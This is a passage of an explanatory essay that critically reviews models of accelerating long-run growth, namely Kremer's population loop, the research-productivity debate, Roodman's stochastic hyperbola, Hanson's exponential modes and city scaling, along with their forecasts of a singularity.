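When ideas become harder to find, growth therefore accelerates less, but it doesn't necessarily stop accelerating. For λ = 1 and β = 1, B is still two-thirds. Kremer shows that one pair of values for λ and β can fit both the modern period and the time before it. If modern technology grows by 2% a year in economies whose population grows by 1%, and B was 1 before the modern period, then λ is 1.2 and β is 0.6.

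Output can also feed back into research as equipment. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues model an economy in which knowledge raises output and a fixed share of output pays for research. On their balanced growth path, this feedback is too weak to sustain growth by itself, so long-run growth still depends on population. If existing knowledge makes discovery much harder and old knowledge goes out of date, the stock of knowledge can overshoot and then shrink. This makes new discoveries easier again, and innovation moves in cycles. They describe the parameter values behind the more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, not an estimate for a real economy.

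### Whether research productivity has fallen

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence for a positive β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity in that field has fallen by a factor of more than 18. They find the same pattern across various industries, products and firms. In an MIT Sloan article about their work, Relihan reports that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

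These figures allow a rough estimate of β. A doubling every 13 years is growth of 5.3% a year, and American output per head has grown by about 1.7% a year. Under the semi-endogenous formula, the ratio of these rates, about 3.1, equals β/λ. If λ is 1 and m is a third, B is roughly zero, so even Kremer's full loop from technology to people would give only exponential growth. With m at 0.1, which Kremer considers possible once capital enters the model, B would be about 0.7. Using modern American research to set β for ancient farmers is questionable, but the calculation shows that a rising growth rate in the past guarantees little about later periods.

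Several replies dispute what "harder" means. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. By that standard, doubling the transistors on a chip from one thousand to two thousand is as large an achievement as doubling them from one billion to two billion. If every researcher always added the same absolute amount to technology, β would be 1 and research productivity would fall by definition. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but percentage growth is the relevant measure for whether growth rates can keep rising.

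The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, but adds that people also get better at finding them. It argues that this improvement must usually have outweighed the added difficulty, because growth has accelerated over the long run. Jones's equation already allows for this improvement through L, and the disagreement is over whether L can keep rising fast enough.

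*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input were rising. Firms whose patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship was fairly steady. However, the average growth of firms fell after allowing for their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. The rise in patents per unit of research input could partly reflect smaller inventions, though the steady link with productivity is some evidence against that. If Fort and colleagues are right, the cause of slow growth may lie outside research, and β from the aggregate figures would be too high. But the loop would be weaker whether or not they are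 right, because it needs research to raise output.

### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's model assumes that income per head stays constant, which requires population to grow at the rate (q/m)·N. This rate rises with N, but people can reproduce only so fast. Once technology raises output faster than population can grow, income per head has to rise, and the model no longer holds.

At low incomes, better-fed people have more surviving children. At higher incomes, population growth slows as income rises. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that higher wages mean parents give up more income to spend time on children, and that parents invest more in education. After this change, called the demographic transition, higher output per person no longer leads to faster population growth. Kremer's regression slope implies that today's 8.3 billion people should be increasing by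 about 4.3% a year, but the actual rate is a little over 0.8%.

If population levels off, technology grows at a constant rate when β is zero, but its growth rate eventually falls towards zero when β is positive. In both cases growth could keep accelerating for some time after the transition begins, because population is still rising.

The blogger Scott Alexander applies this account to the economy and credits most of the good ideas in it to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In his version, extra output used to provide food for more people, and so more inventors. With industry, the extra output went into machines instead, such as tractors, which can do a farmhand's work but can't invent anything. He and Christiano think the Industrial Revolution was when output began to grow faster than people could multiply, so that the gains went into income per head, and not a break in the growth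 of total output. Christiano puts the start of this change in England around 1650.

As evidence, Alexander plots the world economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, on logarithmic scales. The doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that points to the early twenty-first century, then stop falling around 1960. The choice of 2020 affects the graph's shape, as it does in charts of milestones. Measuring from 2050 or 2100 squeezes the recent points together, and a straight line then passes close to them. Christiano's version avoids this problem by plotting doubling times against output, and Alexander says it shows the same pattern.

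The explanation fits the timing poorly. A fall in births during the 1960s could not reduce the number of researchers until the late 1980s, and the research workforce was growing much faster than population in the meantime. Alexander acknowledges that population in the most inventive countries levelled off earlier than in the world as a whole, that a rising share of people became researchers and that easy discoveries ran out, so he expects only a rough match. The broken loop is a good reason why hyperbolic growth could not last, but it doesn't explain why growth stopped accelerating in 1960.

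It also doesn't imply the constant future growth rate that Alexander's flat line suggests, because the share of people in research can't rise forever. Once that share stops rising, with β/λ at 3.1 and population growing by 1% a year, technology would grow by only about 0.3% a year. Alexander thinks AI could restore the loop, because money could then buy researchers directly.

### New technologies from old ones

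In a rival explanation, the feedback comes from technology itself and doesn't require more people. Most inventions combine existing parts. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If people turn a fixed share of the pairs into new components each year, the number of components follows the hyperbolic law with B = 1. Growth is even faster if people also combine three or more components at a time. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed this approach as the theory of the adjacent possible, meaning everything one step away from what already exists.

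Bellina and colleagues, in a model first released in 2024, derived a hyperbola for the rate of milestones from combinations of any size. They also apply the theory to population, output and patents, using a different version for each.

| Series | What combines | Growth law | Fitted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil milestones | groups of any size | hyperbolic rate of new milestones | 2058 ± 18 |
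| Panov's milestones | groups of any size | hyperbolic rate of new milestones | 2016 ± 3 |
| World population since 1000 | pairs of people | B = 1 | 2084 |
| World output since 700 | output and people | B = 0.5 | 2048 |
| US patents | technology codes | exponential | none |

The framework is useful because one general idea can give a hyperbola in the level, a hyperbola only in the rate, or no singularity. The dates also span 68 years, so they don't suggest that everything is heading for one moment. Some of the spread comes from the method, because Bellina and colleagues force the population curve through the figure for 2020, half a century after growth began to slow. They also count the Modis–Kurzweil dates back from 2020, although Modis counted from 2000.

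The individual mechanisms are less convincing. For population, Bellina and colleagues treat pairs of people as potential parents, so births rise with the square of population. But a couple doesn't have more children because there are more potential couples in the world. Pairs make more sense as people who can exchange ideas, which is closer to Kremer's explanation. The model also predicts current growth of about 120 million people a year, while the actual increase is about 75 million. For output, they assume a growth rate proportional to population and take output to be proportional to population squared, which gives B = 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55. However, their figure for output in 2018 is about thirty times the size of the world economy and appears to be the sum of average incomes in 169 countries, so the date of 2048 deserves little weight.

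The discrete version of the model predicts milestones in about 2045 and 2065, the second after the fitted date. Each time step is the gap between one milestone and the next, and each gap is about a third shorter than the last, so the milestones still accumulate at around 2103. Discrete steps remove the accumulation point only if they have a minimum length.

Kremer argues against any version that leaves out population. To reproduce the history of population, a model in which technology's growth depends only on its existing level needs a β of about −3, so each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold. Growth in income per head rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. With β below zero, it should have risen by even more in the twentieth,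 but it did not.

The number of possible combinations matters less if people can try only a few of them. A thousand engineers can test about the same number of designs a year whether there are a million options or a billion. The linear growth of technology codes in American patents is consistent with such a limit, since the number of possible combinations of codes grew enormously over the same period. In the fitted model, it now takes about 821 new patents to add one new code.

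## World output fitted as one accelerating curve

World population stopped following a hyperbola when birth rates fell, but world output kept growing by 3% to 5% a year. If a single accelerating curve still fits anything, output is the best candidate. Roodman made the fullest attempt to fit one while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He calls it an "outside view", a forecast based on how growth has changed in the past. He uses it to challenge the "inside view", based on present circumstances, that population growth will slow, poor countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

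### The output series

Roodman calculates world output for each date by multiplying population by average income in 1990 dollars. In 10,000 BCE about 4 million people lived on a subsistence income of $400 a year, so output was $1.6 billion. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion. He starts in 10,000 BCE partly because he thinks ideas spread differently before people had language, and partly because older figures are even more conjectural.

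Income estimates before 1500 exist for only two dates, the years 1 and 1000. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, estimated average income falls slightly during the Black Death, although European incomes probably rose. The assumption also makes the early output series little more than a population series. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population grew 42-fold and average income by 17%. The early part of the curve therefore adds almost nothing to the population evidence that Kremer had already used.

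### Why the model includes random shocks

Under the hyperbolic law, a smaller economy grows more slowly, so a plague delays all later growth and a lucky invention brings it forward. The usual way of fitting a curve ignores this. It treats each departure from the curve as an error that doesn't affect later output, so the curve's value for 1500 stays the same even if a plague reduces output in 1350. The data are also unevenly spaced. The first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart, so shocks have far longer to compound over the first gap.

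Roodman therefore puts the shocks inside the growth process:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

Y is world output. The first term is the hyperbolic law, and δ is a constant rate of loss or gain, such as the loss from equipment wearing out. In the last, random term, dW is a shock equally likely to be positive or negative, and σ sets its typical size.

A computer can simulate this in small steps. It starts with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, calculates the expected growth, adds a random shock, and repeats from the new level. Each run produces one possible history. In one of the twenty runs that Roodman plots, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. After 10,000 runs, he can sort the values at each date to find the median and percentiles. He can also calculate directly how many runs reach infinite output and when.

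Every run of the model either explodes or eventually dwindles towards zero, and none settles into steady growth or a plateau. Below about $69 million of output, losses outweigh growth on average, but even the economy of 10,000 BCE was more than twenty times that size. As a result, the share of runs from that date that never explode is only about one in six billion in the technical paper and one in 100 million in Roodman's summary of it. For runs starting from 2019, the share is about one in 10^69.

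Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make the explosion possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, however, the chance of avoiding it is only one in 10^69. This is the chance that bad luck shrinks a $74 trillion economy to almost nothing. The fitted equation excludes steady growth of 3% a year from the start, so the figure doesn't measure the likelihood of such growth.

### Estimates of B and the date

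The results depend on where the series begins and on whether it includes every year after 1950 or only every tenth.

| First year | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion date (standard error) | Runs from the first year that never explode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | yearly | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) | 98% |
| 1,000,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) | 61% |
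| 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) | about one in six billion |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row, which gives a 95% range of roughly 2031 to 2063. He reasonably worries that yearly data include booms and recessions around a trend, which would make B look too small. But switching to yearly data moves the date 26 years later, far more than the standard error of eight years suggests. The quoted uncertainty assumes that the equation is right and the data are suitable for it.

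The date is less sensitive to errors in the ancient figures. Roodman multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7 and adjusted later ones by progressively smaller amounts, then did the same in the opposite direction. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. He also compared the model with a single exponential for the whole period, which fits far worse. This shows that growth accelerated, but a few exponentials in sequence would be a harder test for the model, since hardly anyone thinks that one exponential covers both the Stone Age and the twentieth century.

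The same equation gives different dates for other series. For population, B is 0.56 and the median date is 2175. For average world income, B is 1.70 and the date is 2028. For income in France, which Roodman uses to represent the most advanced economies, B is 0.95 and the date is 2065. These differences are a problem for his theory, in which population, capital and technology all become infinite at the same moment. He warns that an equation with one variable suits population and income less well than total output. The income fits are poor. If the simulation starts in 10,000 BCE, the median run for either income series becomes infinite before 6600 BCE.

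### A run of high values, then a run of low ones

Roodman tests the model by comparing output figures with simulations based only on earlier data. For 1820, for example, he fits the equation to the data up to 1700, simulates many paths from 1700 to 1820, and finds the actual figure's percentile among them. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a high one should be no more likely after another high one.

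Output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted range, and output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th. Among Roodman's 14 ranks, three such values in a row would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The four values from 1990 to 2019 are all low. When Roodman ranks the observations using constants fitted to the full series, the ranks fall at every step from 1960. A formal test of whether successive ranks are independent rejects the model (p = 0.007).

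Independent shocks rarely keep output on one side of a model's predictions for long. A long run on one side suggests a lasting change that the equation leaves out, such as a change in how fast new ideas reach factories. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the Industrial Revolution looks like a gentle ripple, and actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. But those simulations spread so widely that staying near their middle is an easy test to pass, especially for a model fitted to the same data.

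The next table shows the misses as growth rates. The second column gives the growth that the preferred fit implies without shocks, starting each period from actual output, and the third gives actual growth. Both are calculated from Roodman's figures. The last column applies the 1/(B·g) rule to actual growth, with B = 0.55, counting from the middle of each period.

| Period | Fitted growth, % a year | Actual growth, % a year | Date implied by actual growth |
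|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2108 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2061 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1978 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2034 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 1995 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2002 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2023 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2045 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2054 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 2053 |
| 2010–2019 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2066 |

World output grew faster than the fitted curve from 1820 to 1980, though only slightly faster by the 1970s, and it has grown more slowly than the curve since. In the 2010s it grew at half the fitted rate.

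Growth in the 1950s implied a singularity in 1995, whereas growth in the 2010s implied one in 2066, so the date moved 71 years later in about 60 years. Refitting the whole model to Roodman's preferred series with 19 more years of data moved the median date 16 years later, from 2031 (using data up to 2000) to 2047 (using data up to 2019).

The fitted date of 2047 is still earlier than the 2066 in the table because the model predicts growth from the level of output, not from its recent growth rate. At the 2019 level, the formula gives growth of 7.1% a year, so the time remaining is 1/(0.552 × 0.071), or about 25 years. Accepting 2047 therefore means believing that the economy's growth rate was due to double immediately.

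The random term makes these failures look milder than they are. In the fit, the typical yearly shock in 2019 is about 10 percentage points, although actual growth stayed between about −1% and 7% from 1950 to 2019. With shocks that large, the weak growth of the 2010s is only about one standard deviation below the model's prediction. Roodman chose this form of shock because it makes the equation solvable, and he says it may misstate how random economic history has been.

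### What Roodman makes of the infinity

Roodman doesn't think that output will become infinite, but he thinks the curve's fit is more than a coincidence, because a small change to standard growth theory produces the same behaviour. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, output is invested in more capital, but technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model, which keeps growth steady.

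Roodman's example instead assumes that output funds investment in every input, including research to improve technology. It begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. Investment is now four times as large, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold, and in the next generation it would grow 49-fold.

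Like Kremer's loop, this one can keep working even if ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's simplified version of the theory, φ = 2B − 1/(2B), where φ measures how existing technology affects the productivity of spending on research. A negative φ means progress makes further progress harder. The fitted B of 0.55 gives a φ of about 0.2, so ideas have become neither much harder nor much easier to find over the very long run. But his adaptation of Bloom and colleagues' calculations on modern American research gives a φ of about −3, which implies a B of only 0.15. At a growth rate of 3.5%, the time remaining would then be about 190 years instead of 52. The theory also requires population to keep rising with output, which it no longer does in rich countries, so even 190 years is probably too short.

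Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that becomes important as growth speeds up. He considers three possible omissions. Inventions take time to spread, but in the equation they spread instantly. People change how much they invest when circumstances change, but the model's investment rates follow a fixed rule. Production also depends on energy and natural resources, which economic activity can use up.

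The delays would prevent an infinite value, but output could still become enormous. Depleting natural resources could instead make output fall. Roodman simulates an economy in which production depletes a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself. At first the renewal helps, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than without it. The takeoff then exhausts the resources, and output collapses to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, because people might respond by changing energy sources or protecting what is left. The simulation uses illustrative numbers, so it shows that the feedback can produce a collapse but does not estimate how likely one is.

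In another of Roodman's simulations, the economy explodes around 1800 if technology, capital and skills each start at 0.03117 units, but decays if they start slightly lower, at 0.03107. He concludes that the human economy may be unstable in both directions, and that economists have concentrated too much on steady growth.

The criticism of Solow is fair, since his model produces steady growth by assuming that some inputs grow steadily. But Roodman's alternative partly assumes instability, because once every input responds to output, lasting steady growth is practically impossible, whatever the data are. Roodman's strongest evidence for instability is that growth has changed greatly before. The main evidence against it is the long period of fairly steady growth in the richest countries, which he says no equally simple theory explains.

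### Use in forecasts of explosive growth

Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used the long-run curve in a 2021 review of whether AI could cause explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. With B at 0.55, a hyperbola reaches that rate about six years before its singularity, or around 2041 for a singularity in 2047.

Davidson treated the curve as one argument among several and didn't adopt its date. He weighed the objections that the ancient data are unreliable, that growth stopped accelerating decades ago, and that the model disregards the current growth rate. He also considered the demographic transition and replied, as Alexander does, that AI could restore the feedback loop that the transition had broken. He concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible if AI became capable enough.

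On this argument, the curve is evidence that growth can accelerate when output feeds back into invention, but it can't be used to predict when AI will close that loop again. Nothing in the data before 2019 ties that event to the 2040s. If the loop did close, the new path would start from the growth rate at that time and have its own B.

The curve also dominates any forecast that averages over possibilities. The fitted model gives some chance that output is infinite by any given future date, so average output at that date is infinite too. This holds even for someone who gives the model a weight of 1% and steady growth a weight of 99%. The average is therefore the same whether the case for the model is strong or weak. The probability of passing a finite threshold such as Davidson's 30% is more useful because it depends on the model's weight.

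Roodman reposted the technical paper in May 2026, but the text is still from June 2020 and the data end in 2019, so the years since then provide a further test. Without shocks, the preferred fit implies that output in 2026 would be about 80% above its 2019 level and growing at almost 10% a year. The world economy has grown much more slowly.

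## World output fitted as a sequence of exponential modes

Roodman's fit has long runs of errors, as one would expect if growth had moved in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fitted a model with such steps to two million years of world output.

Hanson started from a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who converted population estimates into output estimates by assuming that income per head rose linearly with population growth. Hanson measures output in subsistence incomes, so a poor world of 4 million people produces about 4 million units. He distrusted DeLong's figures for dates before 10,000 BCE, which all came from a single 1960 article, and replaced them with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

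The earliest mode therefore depends on two guesses and the figure for 10,000 BCE. Population doubled about every 220,000 years between the first two dates and about every 250,000 years between the last two. Those rates are close enough for one exponential to fit, but three estimates aren't enough to show that growth was steady between them. The researchers Hanson cites claim only that they can't reject exponential growth.

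### Combining the modes

In the simplest version, output is a sum of exponentials,

Y = c1·2^(t/D1) + c2·2^(t/D2) + …

where each D is a mode's doubling time and each c sets its starting size. Every term grows at its own constant rate forever. A fast term starts out negligible, overtakes the slower ones and then sets the pace for the whole economy.

Hanson's draft of May 2000 needs four terms to fit the data this way. The 58-year term has no obvious meaning, and he thinks it is there only because the industrial transition was slower than a plain sum allows. He therefore prefers a different way to combine an old mode x and a new mode y:

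C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity form and use it to describe how easily one input replaces another. When a = 1, it is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and a value close to zero makes it very slow.

| Version | Mode | Doubling time, years | Largest term from | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.7 | about 150 |
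| Sum | Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 7.5 | about 270 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 3.2 | about 15 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 | 1903 | over 6.3 | about 4 |
| Constant elasticity | Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | about 150 |
| Constant elasticity | Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | about 250 |
| Constant elasticity | Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | over 9.2 | about 140 |

The speed-up for hunting compares it with the growth of animal brains, which Hanson treats as the mode before humans.

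In the constant-elasticity version, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). That weight takes about 4.4/(a·(g_new − g_old)) years to rise from 10% to 90%. For farming, Hanson's fitted a of 2.4 gives about 2,400 years, or less than three of farming's doubling times. For industry, a is 0.094 and the same change takes about 430 years, or 68 of industry's doubling times. Hanson attributes the difference to competition for resources. Farmers and hunters needed the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. Better farming, however, released workers for industry, and industry supplied better tools for farming.

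A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year, which the world economy has never reached. With Hanson's constants, the world growth rate is about 1.1% in 1800, 2.5% in 1900, 5% in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020, and keeps rising until well into the 23rd century. The second transition is so slow that the version he prefers contains no steady industrial growth up to the present. It describes the last two centuries as a smooth acceleration, much as a hyperbola does, and differs mainly in that its growth rate eventually levels off.

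Output since he wrote is evidence against that acceleration. His constants imply that output grew by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, and the four-term sum implies about 2.4, but in Roodman's series it only doubled. The four-term sum, with its inexplicable extra mode, was closer because its growth rate is almost constant after 1950.

### Where a new mode might come from

Hanson pictures a new economy growing inside an old one. Many activities grow faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all slow down once its size limits them. Very occasionally, one keeps its pace and raises the whole economy's growth to its own rate.

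If that is right, the industrial mode should have been visible early in some small activity that was already growing at the later rate. Hanson's best candidate is science. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He calls this weak evidence. The doubling time also depends on the measure, since the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10.

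A plain sum of exponentials doesn't explain why a mode begins when it does. Roodman points out that it solves a system of linear equations in which every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Taken literally, it implies that the farming term equalled one person's output around 23,000 BCE and a fraction of a person's before that. Hanson suggests that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may make more attempts at finding one. In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter had built a model with distinct phases, in which a society can switch to a new phase or collapse, and derived the probability of each.

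If the economy had to reach a minimum size before each new mode could begin, the transitions would depend on the level of output, as the growth rate does under the hyperbolic law. Between thresholds, though, the growth rate would stay constant.

### Hanson's forecast

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble earlier ones. Dividing the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in his preferred version gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

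Predicting when the next mode will begin requires an assumption about how long the industrial mode lasts. If it raises output by as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Hanson also counts doublings of the industrial term alone, starting when it becomes the largest term, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

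The four-term sum gives far less consistent answers. Its doubling times are about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, and its dates are 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. The slower doubling times come from treating the unnamed mode as real, so whether the next economy doubles in weeks or years depends on how one describes the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's own estimate also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a new mode within about 50 years that would double output every one month to four years. The final abstract, from December 2000, says the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days within the next century.

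Such a change would come with little warning. In his illustration, the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%, for example from 5% to 5.3%. The year before, the effect is below 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### Two transitions, or three

World output goes through two transitions in the preferred version of the fit. The third speed-up comes from comparing growth in the hunting era with growth in the size of the largest animal brains, which Hanson estimates doubled every 34 million years. He accepts that this isn't a growth rate of output. The comparison has the same problem as Sharov and Gordon's move from genes to brains to Chinese characters, because the unit changes at the point where the speed-up is measured.

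The precision of the forecast depends mostly on the brain transition, which is the doubtful case. If the logarithms of the speed-ups are normally distributed, the two transitions in output alone give a 95% prediction range for the next doubling time of about an hour and a half to seven years, and seven years is slower than the current mode. Adding the brain transition narrows the range to between 3.5 days and seven weeks. The agreement of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks looks precise mainly because three numbers happen to lie close together.

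Hanson also chose the modes after seeing the data. He reports that a plain sum of three terms fits visibly worse than a sum of four, and he describes the fits he kept as "eyeball-pleasing". The plain sum and the constant-elasticity form each have eight adjustable constants, and their average errors are 1.8% and 1.7%. A hyperbola needs only three constants, but his best one has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

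Five extra constants couldn't produce such an improvement if the 54 data points were independent and accurate, but many of the early points are rough estimates, and successive errors are correlated. Hanson finds fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years that neither version explains. He also fitted the hyperbola as a fixed path, without random shocks like Roodman's. A fairer comparison would simulate many histories from a hyperbola with such shocks, fit three modes to each one, and count how often the fit is as good as it is for the real series. If it usually was, the good fit to the real series would not be evidence that the modes exist.

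His best evidence is a test using only data up to 1900. Fitted to those data, the four-term sum predicts that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. That is impressive, although Hanson already knew how the century had turned out when he chose four terms. The constant-elasticity version predicts only 22-fold growth. Its doubling time for industry is nearly the same, at 6.4 years, but it puts the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

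Recent evidence weakens the assumption that an economy left to itself keeps a constant growth rate. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity in many countries and periods has grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. On that pattern, the growth rate of productivity falls as its level rises, so growth within a mode would slow without any outside cause. Growth in population and capital can hide this slowdown in total output for a time, and evidence on productivity in recorded economies is of limited use for judging growth among hunters.

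### Why an endless sequence has a date

A sequence of steady exponential modes can have an accumulation point. This would happen if the current mode doubled output every 15 years, every mode lasted ten doublings, and each were 100 times faster than the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Length of the mode | Total time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 15 years | 150 years | 150 years |
| Next | 55 days | 1.5 years | 151.5 years |
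| Third | 13 hours | 5.5 days | 151.515 years |
| Fourth | 8 minutes | 79 minutes | 151.51515 years |

The total never reaches 151.52 years, however many modes follow. In general, if a mode lasts m doublings, the first doubling time is D and each mode is f times faster, the whole sequence takes

m·D·(1 + 1/f + 1/f² + …) = m·D·f/(f − 1)

which is finite whenever f is above 1. Output grows about a thousandfold in each mode, so an endless sequence sends it to infinity at that date.

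Across several modes, the growth rate also rises with output roughly as it would in hyperbolic growth. Each mode raises output by a factor of 2^m and the growth rate by a factor of f, so the feedback exponent B is log2(f)/m. For f = 100 and m = 10, B is 0.66, near Roodman's 0.55. Hanson's preferred fit has two speed-ups totalling 15.1 doublings of the growth rate after 16.5 doublings of output, so its B is about 0.9, close to Kremer's.

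The dates can differ greatly even when the slopes agree. A smooth hyperbola with B = 0.66 and a starting doubling time of 15 years reaches infinity after about 33 years, but the stepped path takes more than 151 years because its growth rate doesn't change for the first 150. The stepped date is also very sensitive to m, the number of doublings per mode. If the 15-year mode began in 1903, as in Hanson's four-term fit, the accumulation point falls in 2024 with eight doublings per mode, 2054 with ten, and 2085 with twelve.

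The sequence avoids an accumulation point only if the modes run out or each new mode lasts enough extra doublings to offset its faster growth. With f = 100, the second option would require each mode to last a hundred times as many doublings as the one before, so it's much easier to believe that the modes run out. In the example, the economy would have to double ten times during the tenth mode, which would last about five nanoseconds, less time than light takes to travel two metres. The generation time of any real production process would stop the sequence long before then, probably at the third or fourth mode.

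Hanson expects the series of growth modes to end. He notes that even a slow next mode, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years, and he thinks growth would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades at most. He therefore disagrees with believers in a single curve about how many accelerations remain and how abruptly they come. On his account, there could be one more or none, and we can't tell which from past growth rates.

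### Cities that must keep innovating

A related model combines acceleration inside each period with repeated escapes from a singularity. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, whose group included the physicist Geoffrey West, compared cities of different sizes and fitted

Y = Y0·N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is some measure of its activity and β is the scaling exponent. For infrastructure β is around 0.8, so larger cities need fewer petrol stations per head. For wealth and invention it is usually between 1.1 and 1.3. American wages have a β of 1.12, which means that a city twice as large pays about 9% more per person. For new patents β is 1.27, and the difference is about 21%.

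Bettencourt and colleagues then turn this comparison into a growth equation. A city uses its resources to maintain its residents, at a cost R each per year, and to add new ones, at a cost E each:

dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

With β above 1, resources per head rise with size, so a city that starts large enough grows ever faster and reaches infinite population at a finite date. If maintenance costs are small, growth follows the hyperbolic law with B = β − 1. Because real resources are limited, the city in the model stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation changes the constants. This starts a new cycle with a later singularity. But the city is now larger, and the length of each cycle is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so the next innovation has to come within a shorter time.

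As evidence, Bettencourt and colleagues show that New York's population growth accelerated in several bursts, each shorter than the last, separated by brief slowdowns. The lengths fit the formula with β = 1.09. At that value the cycles shorten gradually. Doubling the population shortens them by 6%, and halving them takes a city about 2,200 times as large. The estimated length is also sensitive to β. Bettencourt and colleagues calculate that a city of a million people has about 50 years before its singularity, which seems to assume a β of about 1.1. With a β of 1.2, the same formula gives about six years.

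Whether the resets accumulate depends on how much the city grows between them. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the model to a whole civilisation and say that the cycle lengths add up to a finite time only if β is above 2. That threshold is correct if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle instead multiplies the population by the same factor, which suits a model of faster-than-exponential growth better, the lengths shrink by a constant ratio and add up to a finite time for any β above 1. If β is 1.09, the first cycle lasts 50 years and the population doubles in each cycle, the resets would accumulate after about 830 years.

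Wong and Bartlett argue that a civilisation fails earlier, when the time between required innovations falls below the time an innovation takes, so their argument doesn't rely on the sum. They suggest this failure as a reason why we see no alien civilisations. Their minimum innovation time has the same role as generation time in a sequence of modes, but a civilisation that doesn't innovate in time collapses, whereas Hanson's economy would keep growing at its old rate.

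### Doubts about the scaling exponent

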